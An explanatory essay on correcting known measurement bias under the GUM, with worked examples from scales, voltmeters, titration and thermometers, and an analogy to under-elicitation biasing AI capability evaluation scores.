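# Correcting known measurement bias: the GUM's rule, the reasons for leaving bias uncorrected, and AI capability scores

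## Bias, correction and uncertainty: the basic ideas

Laboratories sometimes know that an instrument reads low and still report its readings uncorrected. Phillips, Eberhardt and Parry (1997) give a hypothetical example in *Guidelines for Expressing the Uncertainty of Measurement Results Containing Uncorrected Bias*. A factory has a machine for measuring parts 100 mm long. The operators check it fifteen times against a reference piece of known length, and its readings average 4 micrometres too short. They could add 4 micrometres to every later reading, but they report what the machine shows. Phillips et al. concede that knowing about a bias and not correcting it "might seem paradoxical", but say it happens rather often.

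It seems paradoxical because the standard rules of measurement, set out in the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* (GUM), assume the opposite. The GUM's core text, JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), assumes that whoever reports a result has already corrected it for every significant effect they know about. Seven international organisations, covering fields from electrical engineering to clinical chemistry, issued the GUM in 1993. In 1997 they set up the JCGM, the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (the science of measurement), to maintain it. An eighth organisation, for laboratory accreditation, joined in 2005.

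In 1977 the International Committee for Weights and Measures noticed that countries had no agreed way of stating uncertainty, and the International Bureau of Weights and Measures sent a questionnaire to 32 national laboratories. Of the 21 that replied, almost all wanted a common procedure, but they did not agree on which one. The GUM eventually provided one, and it is now used well beyond national laboratories. JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023) explains that the international standards for testing, calibration and medical laboratories require these laboratories to evaluate uncertainty, and that much of the software they use follows the GUM's provisions.

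### Error, bias and repetition

A kitchen scale is enough to explain the vocabulary. Every number about the scale is invented.

A cook wants to know the mass of some flour. That mass is the measurand, the particular quantity being measured. A more accurate measurement can require a more detailed definition of the measurand. JCGM gives the example of a steel bar about a metre long. "The length of the bar" is enough for an answer to the nearest millimetre, but an answer to the nearest micrometre requires specifying the temperature and pressure too.

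Suppose a cook weighs a bag of flour whose mass is exactly 500 g, though the cook can't know that. The scale shows 492 g. The error is the result minus the true value, so it is −8 g. The cook weighs the same bag again and gets 497 g, then 494 g. The readings vary because of small changes between weighings, such as where the bag sits on the pan. Over many weighings, though, they average 495 g rather than 500 g.

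JCGM splits the error into random and systematic parts. Random error is the reading minus the average that infinitely many repeats under the same conditions would give. For the first reading, that is 492 − 495 = −3 g. Systematic error is that average minus the true value, 495 − 500 = −5 g. The two add up to the first reading's total error of −8 g. The influences that cause the scatter are random effects. Whatever makes the scale read low, perhaps a worn spring, is a systematic effect once someone has recognised it. It shifts the results consistently, however often the cook repeats the weighing.

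Nobody can know a systematic error exactly, since that would take infinitely many readings and the true value. A laboratory can only estimate it, and JCGM's international vocabulary of metrology defines bias as this "estimate of a systematic measurement error". To get the estimate, a laboratory needs something outside its own instrument. *Measurement Process Characterization*, part of a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists several ways. For example, a reference laboratory can calibrate the instrument or send an item of known value as a blind sample, or several laboratories can measure the same item and compare results. The cook can buy a certified 500 g weight. If the scale shows 495 g for it on average, the estimated bias is −5 g.

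Uncertainty is a different thing from error. Error is the actual distance between a result and the true value, and it stays unknown. Uncertainty describes the range of values that could reasonably belong to the measurand, given what the laboratory knows. Standard uncertainty, written u, expresses that range as a standard deviation. Expanded uncertainty, U, is the standard uncertainty multiplied by a coverage factor k:

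U = k × u

The coverage factor is usually 2 or 3. When the possible values roughly follow a bell curve and the estimate of u is based on enough data, k = 2 gives an interval that should contain the measurand about 95 percent of the time.

An obvious response to doubtful readings is to take more of them. This works well against scatter. If single readings have a standard deviation of s, the average of n independent readings has a standard deviation of s/√n, so four times as many readings halve it. It does nothing about bias. Let the scale's single readings have a standard deviation of 3 g, and for simplicity let every average land exactly on 495 g:

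| Readings averaged | Standard uncertainty from scatter | Average ± expanded uncertainty (k = 2) | Is 500 g inside the interval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 g | 495 ± 6 g | Yes |
| 9 | 1 g | 495 ± 2 g | No |
| 36 | 0.5 g | 495 ± 1 g | No |
| 900 | 0.1 g | 495 ± 0.2 g | No |

If a cook weighs 500 g of flour once on a biased scale, the random uncertainty can still be wide enough to include the true weight. Averaging 900 weighings reduces that uncertainty but leaves the bias, so the result is more precise but also more misleading, because it nearly rules out 500 g.

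The mathematics shows why. JCGM works through the case of an instrument with a fixed offset, and for a simple scale the result comes down to

u² = u²(offset) + s²/n

Here u(offset) is the uncertainty about how far off the scale is. The number of readings, n, appears only in the second term, so taking more readings can shrink that term towards zero but does not change the first. The formula assumes that someone has already added the best estimate of the offset to the result. If nobody has, the result is still off by the full 5 g, and neither term includes that error.

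A systematic effect that nobody has recognised still contributes to the error, but the stated uncertainty cannot account for it. A small stated uncertainty therefore does not guarantee a small error, and its reliability depends on how thorough the search for systematic effects was.

### What a laboratory can do about a bias

It is usually best to remove the cause of a bias. The cook can reset the scale or replace the spring. Eurachem's *Treatment of an observed bias*, a 2017 leaflet from a European network of analytical chemists, recommends trying this first whenever the bias is large enough to matter.

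When chemists extract a substance from a sample, they lose some of it, so the instrument reads low. University of Tartu's *Avoiding/minimizing bias and correcting for bias*, a course page on chemical analysis, describes a remedy. The chemist adds to the sample, as early as possible, a known amount of the same substance made with heavier atoms. The heavy version behaves almost exactly like the ordinary one, so the extraction loses nearly the same share of both, but the instrument can tell them apart by mass. The chemist then works from the ratio of the two signals, in which the losses cancel. However, many substances have no heavy version available, and buying several for a mixture is very expensive.

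If the cause of a bias can't be removed, the laboratory can correct the result. A correction is an amount added to the result, equal to the bias with its sign reversed. For the kitchen scale it is +5 g. If the cook weighs a second bag of flour nine times and the average is 742 g, the corrected result is 747 g. The +5 g is an estimate from nine readings of the certified weight, with a standard uncertainty of about 1 g. Combining that with the 1 g from the scatter of the flour readings gives √(1² + 1²), or about 1.4 g. With k = 2, the cook reports 747 ± 2.8 g. Without the correction, the cook would have reported 742 ± 2 g, a narrower interval that probably excludes the true weight.

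The cook also has to know what kind of bias the scale has. A scale that shows 495 g for a 500 g weight might read 5 g low at every load, or it might read 1 percent low. If it reads 1 percent low, the reading should be multiplied by a correction factor, and the second bag comes out at about 749.5 g instead of 747 g. The cook needs a second check weight of a different mass to tell which bias it is, because the result from the first is consistent with both.

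The remaining option is to leave the reading uncorrected and say so. In the factory example, Phillips and colleagues would have the operators print the machine's reading and state the bias of −4.0 micrometres beside it. They would also make the uncertainty interval asymmetric, extending 14.6 micrometres above the reading and only 6.6 below, because the true length probably lies above. Anyone who receives that result can still correct it. NIST's *Treatment of uncorrected bias* goes further and calls reporting the measurement as taken, with an adjusted uncertainty, the best course in some cases, such as when nobody fully understands what causes the bias.

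A laboratory can leave a result uncorrected without saying so. Eurachem lists "no action" among the options that chemists' guidelines allow for an uncorrected result. Not disclosing this is much worse for the reader, who cannot tell the result from a corrected one.

### AI capability scores

An AI capability score is also a measurement. Evaluators give a model a set of tasks, perhaps a hundred programming problems, and report the share it completes. The score depends on both the model and how they set up the test. Part of that setup is elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, computing budget and training that evaluators use to draw out what the model can do. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives examples: prompts that encourage the model to break a task into parts, access to a command line or the internet, and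 generating several answers to pick the best.

Under-elicitation is testing that draws out less than the model could do. The elicitation gap is the difference between the measured score and the score that better elicitation would give. The gap can be large. AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

All this assumes that a model has an ability separate from its score. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) draws on a philosophical account in which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". The framework calls having the capability "competence" and successfully showing it "performance", but a test observes only performance. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI abilities, takes the stricter view that a claim about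 a model's capabilities is only a claim about one testing configuration if it leaves out the elicitation.

Under-elicitation normally pushes a score below what the model can do. Guidelines published by METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates AI models, describe "spurious" failures, which a small fix would cure and which have little to do with ability. For example, the test software may cut off the end of the instructions, the model may refuse on ethical grounds when a little further training would probably remove the refusal, or it may submit an answer without checking it, with plenty of its computing budget left. Each of these problems can make a model fail a task it could have done, but none of them makes it succeed at a task beyond its ability.

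Suppose a test has 100 tasks and a model can do 60 of them. A software fault cuts off the instructions on one task in six, including 10 of those 60. The model would have failed the other 40 anyway, so it scores 50. As with the kitchen scale, running the test a thousand times with the same fault would give 50 again, with a very small uncertainty.

Some faults can take too much work to fix across a large test. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that a person can step in when a model runs into a refusal, a CAPTCHA or a crashed server, but only if there are a few tasks rather than hundreds.

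A score can also be too high. The model may have memorised the solutions from its training data, a problem on which METR gives separate advice. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* also notes that benchmarks resemble the tasks that suit reinforcement learning, the training by trial and reward that developers now use heavily, so a model may do better on the benchmark than on messier work. The total bias of a score could therefore have either sign, even though weak elicitation lowers the score.

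Unlike the cook, evaluators who suspect under-elicitation often know the sign of the bias but not its size, and they have nothing as simple as a certified weight to measure it with.

The sign of the bias matters because developers and regulators use the scores to judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold, the level of ability at which they require further safeguards. One developer's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), calls for elicitation in the in-depth tests for such thresholds, partly to "avoid underestimating model capabilities". The EU's code of practice for AI requires the developers who sign it to use at least state-of-the-art methods that minimise under-elicitation, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Similarly, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global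 AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that the worst behaviour testers find is typically only a lower bound on the worst the model could do.

Suppose, in the same invented example, that the threshold for extra safeguards is a score of 55. The model can do 60 of the tasks, but the faulty test reports 50, so the developer releases it without the safeguards. If the model could do only 50 and the test reported 60, the developer would add safeguards that the model did not need.

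## The case for correcting every recognized effect

In clause 3.2.4 of the GUM's core text, JCGM assumes that a result has been "corrected for all recognized significant systematic effects" and that someone has made every effort to find such effects. This is the closest the GUM comes to requiring laboratories to correct their results. Its uncertainty formulas rely on this assumption, so the uncertainty they give applies only to the corrected result.

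Under clause 3.2.3 of the GUM, a laboratory corrects for effects that are significant relative to the accuracy the measurement needs. A cook can ignore a bias of 0.1 g that a pharmacist has to correct. The GUM assumes that the expected error from that effect is zero after the correction. The actual error is probably not zero, but the possible errors on either side are assumed to balance, so the laboratory has no reason to shift the result further.

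Under clause 3.4.4, laboratories may also ignore a correction that is insignificant compared with the combined standard uncertainty, which is the standard uncertainty from all sources together. They may apply a correction but ignore its uncertainty if that uncertainty adds almost nothing to the total.

The GUM's core text states the rule most firmly in a note to clause 6.3.1. Some laboratories know a correction but widen the stated uncertainty instead of applying it. The GUM says this "should be avoided", and that laboratories should leave known significant effects uncorrected "only in very special circumstances". One such circumstance is a calibration curve for which correcting every point separately would cost too much.

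The GUM assumes correction, recommends it, and allows exceptions. NIST's guidelines are much the same, with correction "strongly recommended" but possibly impractical when resources are limited. JCGM took a stricter position in a 2020 part of the GUM about measurement models, which calls it "scientifically unsound" to leave out a correction of known value and inflate the uncertainty instead. The older text is still current, and JCGM's 2023 introduction to the GUM lists both documents.

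### The voltmeter example

JCGM illustrates clause 3.2.4 with a voltmeter but gives no numbers, so the numbers here are invented. An engineer wants to measure the voltage of a source with an internal resistance of 100 kΩ. The voltmeter has a resistance of 10 MΩ, a hundred times as much. It draws a small current from the source, which causes a voltage drop across the internal resistance and so lowers the voltage the engineer is trying to measure. The meter shows 5.000 V.

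The source and the meter share the voltage in proportion to their resistances, so the engineer can work backwards:

V = reading × (1 + R(source)/R(meter)) = 5.000 × (1 + 0.01) = 5.050 V

The correction is +50 mV, and it is uncertain because the two resistances are themselves measured. Suppose the engineer knows that their ratio is 0.0100 with a standard uncertainty of 2 percent, or 0.0002. The correction then has a standard uncertainty of 5.000 V × 0.0002 = 0.001 V, or 1 mV. If nothing else contributes to the uncertainty, the engineer reports 5.050 ± 0.002 V, with k = 2.

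The bias is 50 mV, and the reading corrected for it has a remaining uncertainty of 1 mV from the correction. Even rough knowledge of an effect can be enough to remove most of it. If the engineer knew the ratio only to 20 percent, the correction would have a standard uncertainty of 10 mV, a fifth of the bias.

The engineer could instead report 5.000 V and add the bias to the expanded uncertainty, giving 5.000 ± 0.052 V. This interval runs from 4.948 V to 5.052 V, so it contains 5.050 V. But it is 26 times as wide as the corrected interval, and the engineer already has good reason to reject almost every voltage in it.

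There is another common way to widen the uncertainty, which *About not Correcting for Systematic Effects* (2019) derives from the average squared error one should expect. If y is the best estimate and y′ is the uncorrected one, then

u(y′) = √(u²(y) + (y − y′)²)

For the voltmeter this is √(1² + 50²), or about 50 mV. With k = 2 the interval becomes 5.000 ± 0.100 V, which is wider still. According to the same paper, the GUM does not recommend an uncertainty for an uncorrected estimate.

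### Why a best estimate and not a safe one

JCGM gives its reasons in Annex E, where it contrasts the GUM with older methods. Laboratories using those methods often made their uncertainties deliberately large, calling them "safe" or "conservative", so that nobody could accuse them of understating the doubt. JCGM instead wants a best estimate of the value and a realistic uncertainty.

One reason is that errors in either direction are usually risky. Clause E.2.1 makes this argument about the stated uncertainty. If it is too small, people trust the result too much, sometimes with disastrous consequences. If it is too large, they may buy more expensive instruments than they need, throw away good, costly products, or turn down a calibration laboratory that was good enough.

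Leaving a known bias uncorrected can be cautious at one end of a range and dangerous at the other. Many vaccines have to stay between 2 and 8 °C. Suppose a pharmacy's refrigerator thermometer reads 1 °C too high. When the refrigerator is at 7.5 °C, the thermometer shows 8.5 °C, and the pharmacist throws away good vaccine. When the refrigerator is at 1.5 °C, the thermometer shows 2.5 °C, and the pharmacist keeps vaccine that has been too cold.

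JCGM says that one cannot "normally" choose a safe direction, which leaves room for a result that has a single use and only one kind of serious mistake. Even then, JCGM warns in the note to clause 6.3.1 against confusing an uncertainty with a safety limit. The uncertainty depends on what the laboratory knows, while a safety limit also depends on what could go wrong and how bad it would be, which the laboratory may not know. If the engineer's voltage will supply a delicate circuit, the designer might add a margin of 0.15 V. A report of 5.050 ± 0.002 V lets the designer do that, and lets another designer choose a different margin. A report of 5.0 ± 0.2 V already includes a margin, and nobody can tell how much of the 0.2 V is uncertainty and how much is caution.

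JCGM does not object to such margins. Users, or laboratories acting for them, can multiply a stated uncertainty by whatever factor suits the user. But the laboratory has to evaluate the uncertainty realistically first and then state the factor, so that anyone can undo the multiplication.

Another reason is that one laboratory's result is often another's starting point. Suppose someone connects ten of these sources in series and adds up their corrected readings, which total 50.50 V. All ten corrections use the same resistance ratio, so if one is slightly too big they all are, and the standard uncertainty of the total is 10 × 1 mV = 10 mV. JCGM gives a similar example of ten resistors calibrated against the same standard. Each resistor has a standard uncertainty of 0.1 Ω, and the chain of ten has a standard uncertainty of 1 Ω. The usual formula for independent errors would wrongly give 0.32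 Ω.

The uncorrected readings add up to 50.00 V, which is half a volt too low. Each reading has a widened interval of ± 52 mV, and someone adding the readings may reasonably treat these uncertainties as independent. The combined uncertainty is then √10 × 52 mV, or about 164 mV, so the reported total is 50.00 ± 0.16 V. The true total, about 50.50 V, is well outside that interval. The widened interval was adequate for a single reading but not for the sum, because it did not show that all ten errors had the same sign.

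JCGM also wants to treat every source of uncertainty alike. Older methods sorted uncertainties into random and systematic, combined each kind by its own rules, and often reported them separately. But the same uncertainty can change from random to systematic. When a laboratory calibrates a reference weight, the scatter in its readings is random. Once the certificate is printed, any error the scatter left in the certified value is fixed, and it becomes a systematic effect for everyone who uses the weight. Under the GUM, laboratories express every component as a standard deviation and combine them all in the same way.

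This works only because of the corrections. A standard deviation describes a spread of possible errors around zero. The 1 mV left over after the voltmeter correction is such a spread, but the 50 mV bias is a shift in a known direction. Adding its square to those of the other components treats it as equally likely to have been −50 mV.

A fixed offset never varies, so someone who defines probability as a long-run frequency cannot assign it a standard deviation. The JCGM instead treats probability as a degree of belief, so a laboratory can use a standard deviation to describe both its uncertainty about a fixed offset and the scatter in its readings.

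### Effects that push one way

The voltmeter is an easy case because the engineer can calculate the effect. JCGM's clause F.2.4.4 covers effects whose direction is known but whose size nobody has measured.

Its example is titration, a way of finding out how much of a substance is in a solution. The chemist adds a reagent bit by bit until a signal, such as a change of colour, shows that the reaction is complete. The chemist always adds slightly more than necessary, and never less. JCGM's procedure is to choose a probability distribution for the excess, subtract its average and include its variance in the uncertainty. If the chemist judges that the excess lies somewhere between 0 and C, with every value equally likely, then

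average excess = C/2

variance = C²/12

Suppose the chemist has added 20.00 mL and judges from the size of the drops that the excess is at most 0.06 mL. (These numbers are invented.) The chemist can correct for the excess without measuring it by subtracting half this limit, which gives 20.00 − 0.03 = 19.97 mL. The excess contributes a standard uncertainty of 0.06/√12, or about 0.017 mL.

The correction does depend on the distribution. JCGM also gives the formulas for half of a bell curve, in which small excesses are more likely than large ones. With a width parameter of σ = 0.03 mL, the correction is σ√(2/π), or 0.024 mL, and the standard uncertainty is 0.018 mL. The two corrections differ by 0.006 mL, about a third of the standard uncertainty, so the chemist's choice of distribution hardly matters here.

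A less obvious example is the height of a column of liquid. If the measuring device leans slightly in any direction, the distance along it is longer than the true height. JCGM therefore corrects by the average effect of the possible leans, which is not zero even though the most likely single lean is zero. For a reading of 1,000 mm and a device that can lean in only one plane, with a standard uncertainty of 0.02 radians (about one degree) in its angle, the correction is −0.2 mm and its standard uncertainty is 0.28 mm. JCGM applies the correction despite its being smaller than its own uncertainty. In its 2020 text, JCGM describes such a correction as sometimes convenient for random effects whose possible values are lopsided, but its more general advice for these effects is to build a statistical model of how the readings arise and estimate the result from that.

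These are the GUM's closest counterparts to suspected under-elicitation, where evaluators know which way an effect pushes a score but not how far. Unlike the evaluators, the chemist can base C on the size of a drop.

### What counts as recognised

JCGM acknowledges in clause 3.3.2 that the stated uncertainty cannot cover unrecognised effects. The requirement to make every effort to identify effects is meant to stop laboratories from avoiding corrections by not looking for anything to correct. Eurachem reads clause 3.2.4 as implying that chemists should investigate all known sources of bias while developing a method.

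Laboratories also have some obligation to account for effects they only suspect. In the introduction to the core text, JCGM refers to evaluating the "known or suspected" components of error. In Annex E, it responds to the objection that some systematic effects need separate treatment, such as a flaw in the principle of a method that shifts every result by the same unknown amount. JCGM answers that if a laboratory believes such an offset might exist and might be large enough to matter, it can describe the offset with a probability distribution, however simple, and include it in the uncertainty.

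The 2020 text separates well-understood effects, which a laboratory can estimate accurately enough for a correction to improve the result, from poorly understood ones, whose size or even direction it knows little about. JCGM thinks no useful correction is possible for a poorly understood effect, so the laboratory assumes the effect is zero on average and widens the uncertainty instead of correcting the result. Further study can move an effect from one group to the other.

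By this standard, evaluators who suspect under-elicitation must treat it as a recognised effect, even if nobody has measured it. They would at least have to include it in the score's uncertainty. Whether they should also correct the score depends on how much they know about the size of the effect.

The only way to find effects that nobody suspects is to search for them. JCGM suggests measuring the same quantity by a different method, or in a different laboratory, and comparing the results. This matters most for a method whose results vary less than those of any known alternative, because such a method looks excellent but can still have an offset. JCGM thinks the uncertainty of the method itself may be the hardest component to evaluate, and often the laboratory can rely only on its general knowledge of the physical world.

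### Can a correction do more harm than good?

Pavese (2012), in *Corrections and input quantities in GUM-compliant models*, agrees that correcting is good scientific practice, as essential as repeating a measurement, but objects that the GUM underplays how badly a correction can go wrong. Pavese calls the idea that corrections exactly compensate for fixed effects "a very strong assumption". A laboratory may have overlooked an influence, used the wrong equation, or put the wrong values into the right one. The correction then changes the result without necessarily bringing it closer to the truth.

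In the voltmeter example, this could happen if the engineer misread the manual and the meter's resistance is really 1,000 MΩ. The true voltage is then 5.0005 V, so the meter's original reading was almost exactly right. The corrected result, 5.050 ± 0.002 V, is off by about 25 times its expanded uncertainty. If a colleague had distrusted the correction and reported 5.000 ± 0.052 V, that interval would have contained the true value.

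When a laboratory doesn't trust a correction, Pavese considers it "much less critical" to enlarge the uncertainty than to alter the value. The arrangement under which national laboratories recognise each other's measurements follows this approach. If they compare results and find systematic differences they cannot resolve, they only have to enlarge their uncertainties until the results are compatible, and the arrangement does not advise them to change their values.

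I think it is possible to answer part of this on JCGM's behalf.

 

The assumption of zero expected error describes what the laboratory knows, and JCGM states that a corrected result is still only an estimate, partly because corrections are imperfect. If the engineer had reason to think the 50 mV correction was 10 mV too large, the right correction would be 40 mV. Under the formula for uncorrected results, leaving out the correction always increases the expected squared error, as the engineer estimates it, by the square of the correction.

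That calculation is reliable only if the engineer states the uncertainty honestly. In the misread-manual example, the engineer's mistake was claiming to know the resistance ratio to 2 percent. Suppose the engineer had instead considered 10 MΩ and 1,000 MΩ equally likely values for the meter's resistance. The correction would then be either 50 mV or 0.5 mV, with an average of about 25 mV and a standard uncertainty of about 25 mV. The engineer would report 5.025 ± 0.050 V, which covers both possibilities.

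Pavese would not be entirely satisfied with that, and asks what justifies using the middle of a range as the expected value when the range only expresses ignorance. The question applies to the titration. One answer is that leaving the volume uncorrected also assumes a value for the excess, zero, which is at the extreme end of the range. If every excess between 0 and C really is equally likely, correcting by C/2 reduces the average squared error from C²/3 to C²/12. But this depends on the chemist having grounds for the even spread and for C, since an invented C would make the correction arbitrary too.

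Pavese sees a contradiction in the GUM's core text, which includes corrections among the inputs to the equation for a result but also assumes that the result has already been corrected. Instead of treating corrections as a separate step, Pavese proposes entering each one into the equation like any other input, with its own range of possible values, and calculating the result and its uncertainty together.

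JCGM's 2020 text takes much the same approach. When a laboratory weighs an object in air, for example, the air holds the object up slightly, so the equation for its mass includes a term for the density of the air times the object's volume. The laboratory can measure the air density or use an average value with a larger uncertainty. JCGM even lets a laboratory set a correction to zero, as long as the correction stays in the equation and its uncertainty is included. Laboratories can use this option for corrections they don't trust, but it doesn't excuse leaving out a correction whose value they know.

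Metrologists hold a wide range of views on corrections, according to a 2026 article in the OIML Bulletin, published by the International Organization of Legal Metrology. The article advises against making any single approach mandatory for all measurements.

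## Leaving bias uncorrected because correction costs too much

Adding 4 micrometres to one reading takes almost no effort, but a factory may take thousands of readings. Phillips and colleagues argue that factories often have limited instruments, operators with limited training and many parts to measure. If the instrument cannot apply a correction itself, someone has to do it with paper and pencil, which is slow and causes mistakes. If an operator measuring the 100 mm parts subtracts the 4 micrometres instead of adding them, the error doubles to 8 micrometres, and the record shows no sign of it.

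A laboratory can't always automate the correction. An instrument may be sensitive to temperature, air pressure or humidity but have no sensor for it. The user could measure the temperature separately but may be locked out of the software that records the results. NIST points out that changing the software may be expensive even when a laboratory can do it, and that correcting a bias may not make economic sense if the bias doesn't affect the product's commercial value.

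A correction also has to be kept up to date. *Good practice in evaluating measurement uncertainty* (van der Veen, Cox and colleagues, 2021), a collection of worked examples, includes an instrument whose correction was +0.3 in its first two calibrations, −0.15 a year later and +0.1 the year after that. Still adding 0.3 in the third year would have made the readings worse than leaving them uncorrected.

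The practitioners' case is most convincing when the biased instrument still meets the customer's needs. Phillips et al. describe a manufacturer whose position indicators all read about 0.5 percent too high, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percent across indicators. The customer requires accuracy to within 1 percent. Nearly all the indicators read between 0.3 and 0.7 percent high, so they meet the specification. The manufacturer could adjust the production process or correct each unit, but either would be expensive and would only give this customer accuracy it doesn't require.

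Another customer might, because the indicators' errors all have the same sign and would add up in a total, as the ten voltmeter errors did. The customer couldn't tell this from a promise of "within 1 percent". Van der Veen et al. think this is typical, and that laboratories fold a bias into the uncertainty to save time and effort, usually without realizing the problems this causes for people who use the results later.

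In its uncertainty guidelines, NIST accepts limited resources as a reason for not correcting bias, but still asks laboratories to follow the rest of the guidelines as closely as they can. So a laboratory that lacks the resources to correct every reading still has to decide what to report, and some options are much better than others.

### The GUM's exception

The GUM's own exception for cost is in clause F.2.4.5. It concerns an instrument that works over a range, such as a temperature sensor, and needs a different correction at each point. JCGM accepts that calculating a separate correction and a separate uncertainty for every point may involve "unacceptable expense". Laboratories in this position often leave the readings alone and quote one uncertainty for the whole range, made up of the largest expanded uncertainty plus the largest correction:

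reading ± (U(max) + b(max))

JCGM offers an alternative that is nearly as simple. The laboratory averages the correction over the range and adds this average to every reading. Since the average is too large at some points and too small at others, the laboratory also works out the variance of the individual corrections around it. The standard uncertainty for the whole range then comes from

u² = u²(reading) + u²(finding the correction) + u²(spread of the correction around its average)

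The first two terms are averages over the range. The second accounts for the laboratory's imperfect measurement of the corrections.

A hypothetical thermometer measures from 0 to 100 °C. It is accurate at 0 °C and reads 2 °C too low at 100 °C, and the correction rises linearly from 0 to 2 °C over that range. All other sources of uncertainty, including the uncertainty in the corrections, combine to a standard uncertainty of 0.5 °C at every temperature.

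The average correction is 1 °C. The individual corrections are spread evenly between 0 and 2, so their variance is 2²/12, or 0.33, by the same formula as for the titration. The standard uncertainty is then √(0.25 + 0.33), or 0.76 °C, and with k = 2 the expanded uncertainty is 1.53 °C. When the thermometer shows 80.0 °C, the laboratory has three choices:

| What the laboratory does | Result | Width of the interval |
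|---|---|---|
| Applies the exact correction for 80 °C | 81.6 ± 1.0 °C | 2.0 °C |
| Applies the average correction (the GUM's route) | 81.0 ± 1.53 °C | 3.06 °C |
| Leaves the reading alone and adds the largest correction to U | 80.0 ± 3.0 °C | 6.0 °C |

Applying the average correction roughly halves the width of the interval, and the only extra work is adding 1 °C to each reading.

The wider interval is more reliable at the ends of the range, though. If the other errors follow a bell curve, ± 3.0 °C contains the true temperature at least 95 percent of the time at every point in the range. The GUM's interval contains it about 96 percent of the time on average. That figure is close to 100 percent in the middle of the range but only about 85 percent at either end, where the average correction is wrong by a full degree. Someone who uses the thermometer only near 100 °C would therefore trust the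 GUM's interval too much. Such a user needs to know what U represents, and JCGM requires the laboratory to state this clearly when it uses one average correction throughout.

Under JCGM's clause, a laboratory can apply one average correction instead of a hundred different ones. To calculate that average, it has to know how the correction varies over the range, so the exception doesn't help a laboratory that cannot afford to find out what the bias is. The readings stay as they are only if the average happens to be zero, for example if the correction runs from −1 °C at one end to +1 °C at the other.

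### Writing the interval around the uncorrected reading

Phillips et al. go further than JCGM and let the operators report exactly what the machine shows. In their method, a complete statement has three parts: the combined standard uncertainty, worked out as if the result had been corrected, the bias with its sign, and an expanded uncertainty that takes the bias into account. If δ is the bias and U is the expanded uncertainty that a corrected result would have, the interval extends

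U − δ above the reading, and U + δ below it.

For the machine that measures 100 mm parts, the uncertainty has three sources. The reference piece contributes 1.5 micrometres, and everything unconnected with the bias contributes 5.0. The fifteen check readings have a standard deviation of 3.0, so their average contributes 3.0/√15. Together,

u = √(5.0² + 3.0²/15 + 1.5²) = 5.3 micrometres

With k = 2, U is 10.6 micrometres. The bias is −4.0 micrometres, so the interval extends 10.6 + 4.0 = 14.6 micrometres above the reading and 10.6 − 4.0 = 6.6 micrometres below it.

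If the operators had corrected the reading, they would have added 4.0 micrometres and reported the new value ± 10.6 micrometres. That covers the same range of lengths, from 6.6 micrometres below the original reading to 14.6 above it, so the two reports differ only in the value they state first.

The saving is therefore in presentation, but it can still be worth having. Suppose the parts have to be within 50 micrometres (an invented figure) of 100 mm, and the factory accepts a part only if its whole interval is inside those limits. If the operators corrected every reading, they would accept corrected values within 39.4 micrometres of 100 mm. They can make the same decisions without correcting by accepting readings from 43.4 micrometres below 100 mm to 35.4 micrometres above it. The factory then changes its two acceptance limits once instead of correcting every reading. Phillips et al. note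 that users who can't change how an instrument records its results may still be able to set its acceptance limits.

None of this avoids the work of finding the bias. The operators had to buy or borrow a reference piece of known length, measure it fifteen times and work out the uncertainty of the average. Phillips et al. allow an estimated bias in place of a measured one, but the estimate needs a basis. In their example, a factory's temperature varies between 20 and 30 °C, while the standard temperature for stating lengths is 20 °C. They calculate a bias of +6.5 micrometres from the average temperature of 25 °C and the known expansion rates of the part and the machine's scale. An AI evaluator who suspects under-elicitation, but has no idea whether it lowered a score by 2 points or 20, could not give a figure for the bias.

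The method works less well when the bias is larger than U. One end of the interval then falls on the wrong side of the reading, and the formula gives a negative uncertainty. Phillips et al. expect this to confuse people, so they replace any negative value with zero. For the position indicators, the bias is +0.5 percent and U is 0.2 percent. The true position is probably 0.3 to 0.7 percent below the reading, but the rule gives an interval from 0 to 0.7 percent below it. This interval is nearly twice as wide as necessary and includes positions the manufacturer has good reason to rule out. A reader can still recover the narrower interval, because the statement includes the bias and the standard uncertainty.

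### Why the root-sum-square figure causes trouble

Many laboratories use the simpler formula from the voltmeter example, which adds the squared bias to the other squared uncertainties as if the bias were another source of uncertainty. Phillips et al. wrote their paper partly because they had seen people in industry doing this, believing it followed the GUM.

There are two versions, depending on whether the laboratory adds the bias before or after multiplying by k. Phillips et al. compared both with their own method, for k = 2 and errors that follow a bell curve. The middle column below shows how often the interval contains the true value when the bias is twice the standard uncertainty. The last column shows how much of a part's permitted range the interval takes up when the bias is four times the standard uncertainty, in a factory where the interval for a corrected result would take up a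 quarter of that range.

| Method | True value inside the interval | Share of the permitted range |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the reading | 95% | 25% |
| Asymmetric interval | 95% | 37.5% |
| Add the squared bias before multiplying by k | Nearly 100% | Over 100% |
| Add the squared bias after multiplying by k | Under 80% | 56% |

An interval wider than the permitted range is useless for inspection, because no reading could show that a part is acceptable. The other version fails more dangerously, because its stated confidence level is 95 percent but its actual level is less than 80 percent.

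The first version does have a mathematical basis, which Krystek (2010), in *Bayesian theory of systematic measurement deviations*, traces to Gauss. Let Y be the unknown true value, y the best estimate of it and y′ the uncorrected reading. The distance from the reading to the truth has two parts:

Y − y′ = (Y − y) + (y − y′)

Squaring this and averaging over all the values Y might have gives

average of (Y − y′)² = u²(y) + (y − y′)²

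The cross term disappears because Y − y averages zero, which makes y the best estimate. Krystek then treats the quantity on the left as the variance of the uncorrected reading and takes its square root as the uncertainty. Under this formula, ignoring information makes a result less certain, as it should.

In *About not Correcting for Systematic Effects*, Klauenberg, Wübbeler and Elster dispute the last step. They conclude that the result is not a standard uncertainty and cannot serve as an input when calculating the uncertainty of another quantity.

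If the kitchen scale reads 5 g low at every load, a corrected weight still has a standard uncertainty of 1.4 g. Leaving the bias uncorrected and including it in the uncertainty instead raises the standard uncertainty to √(1.4² + 5²), or 5.2 g.

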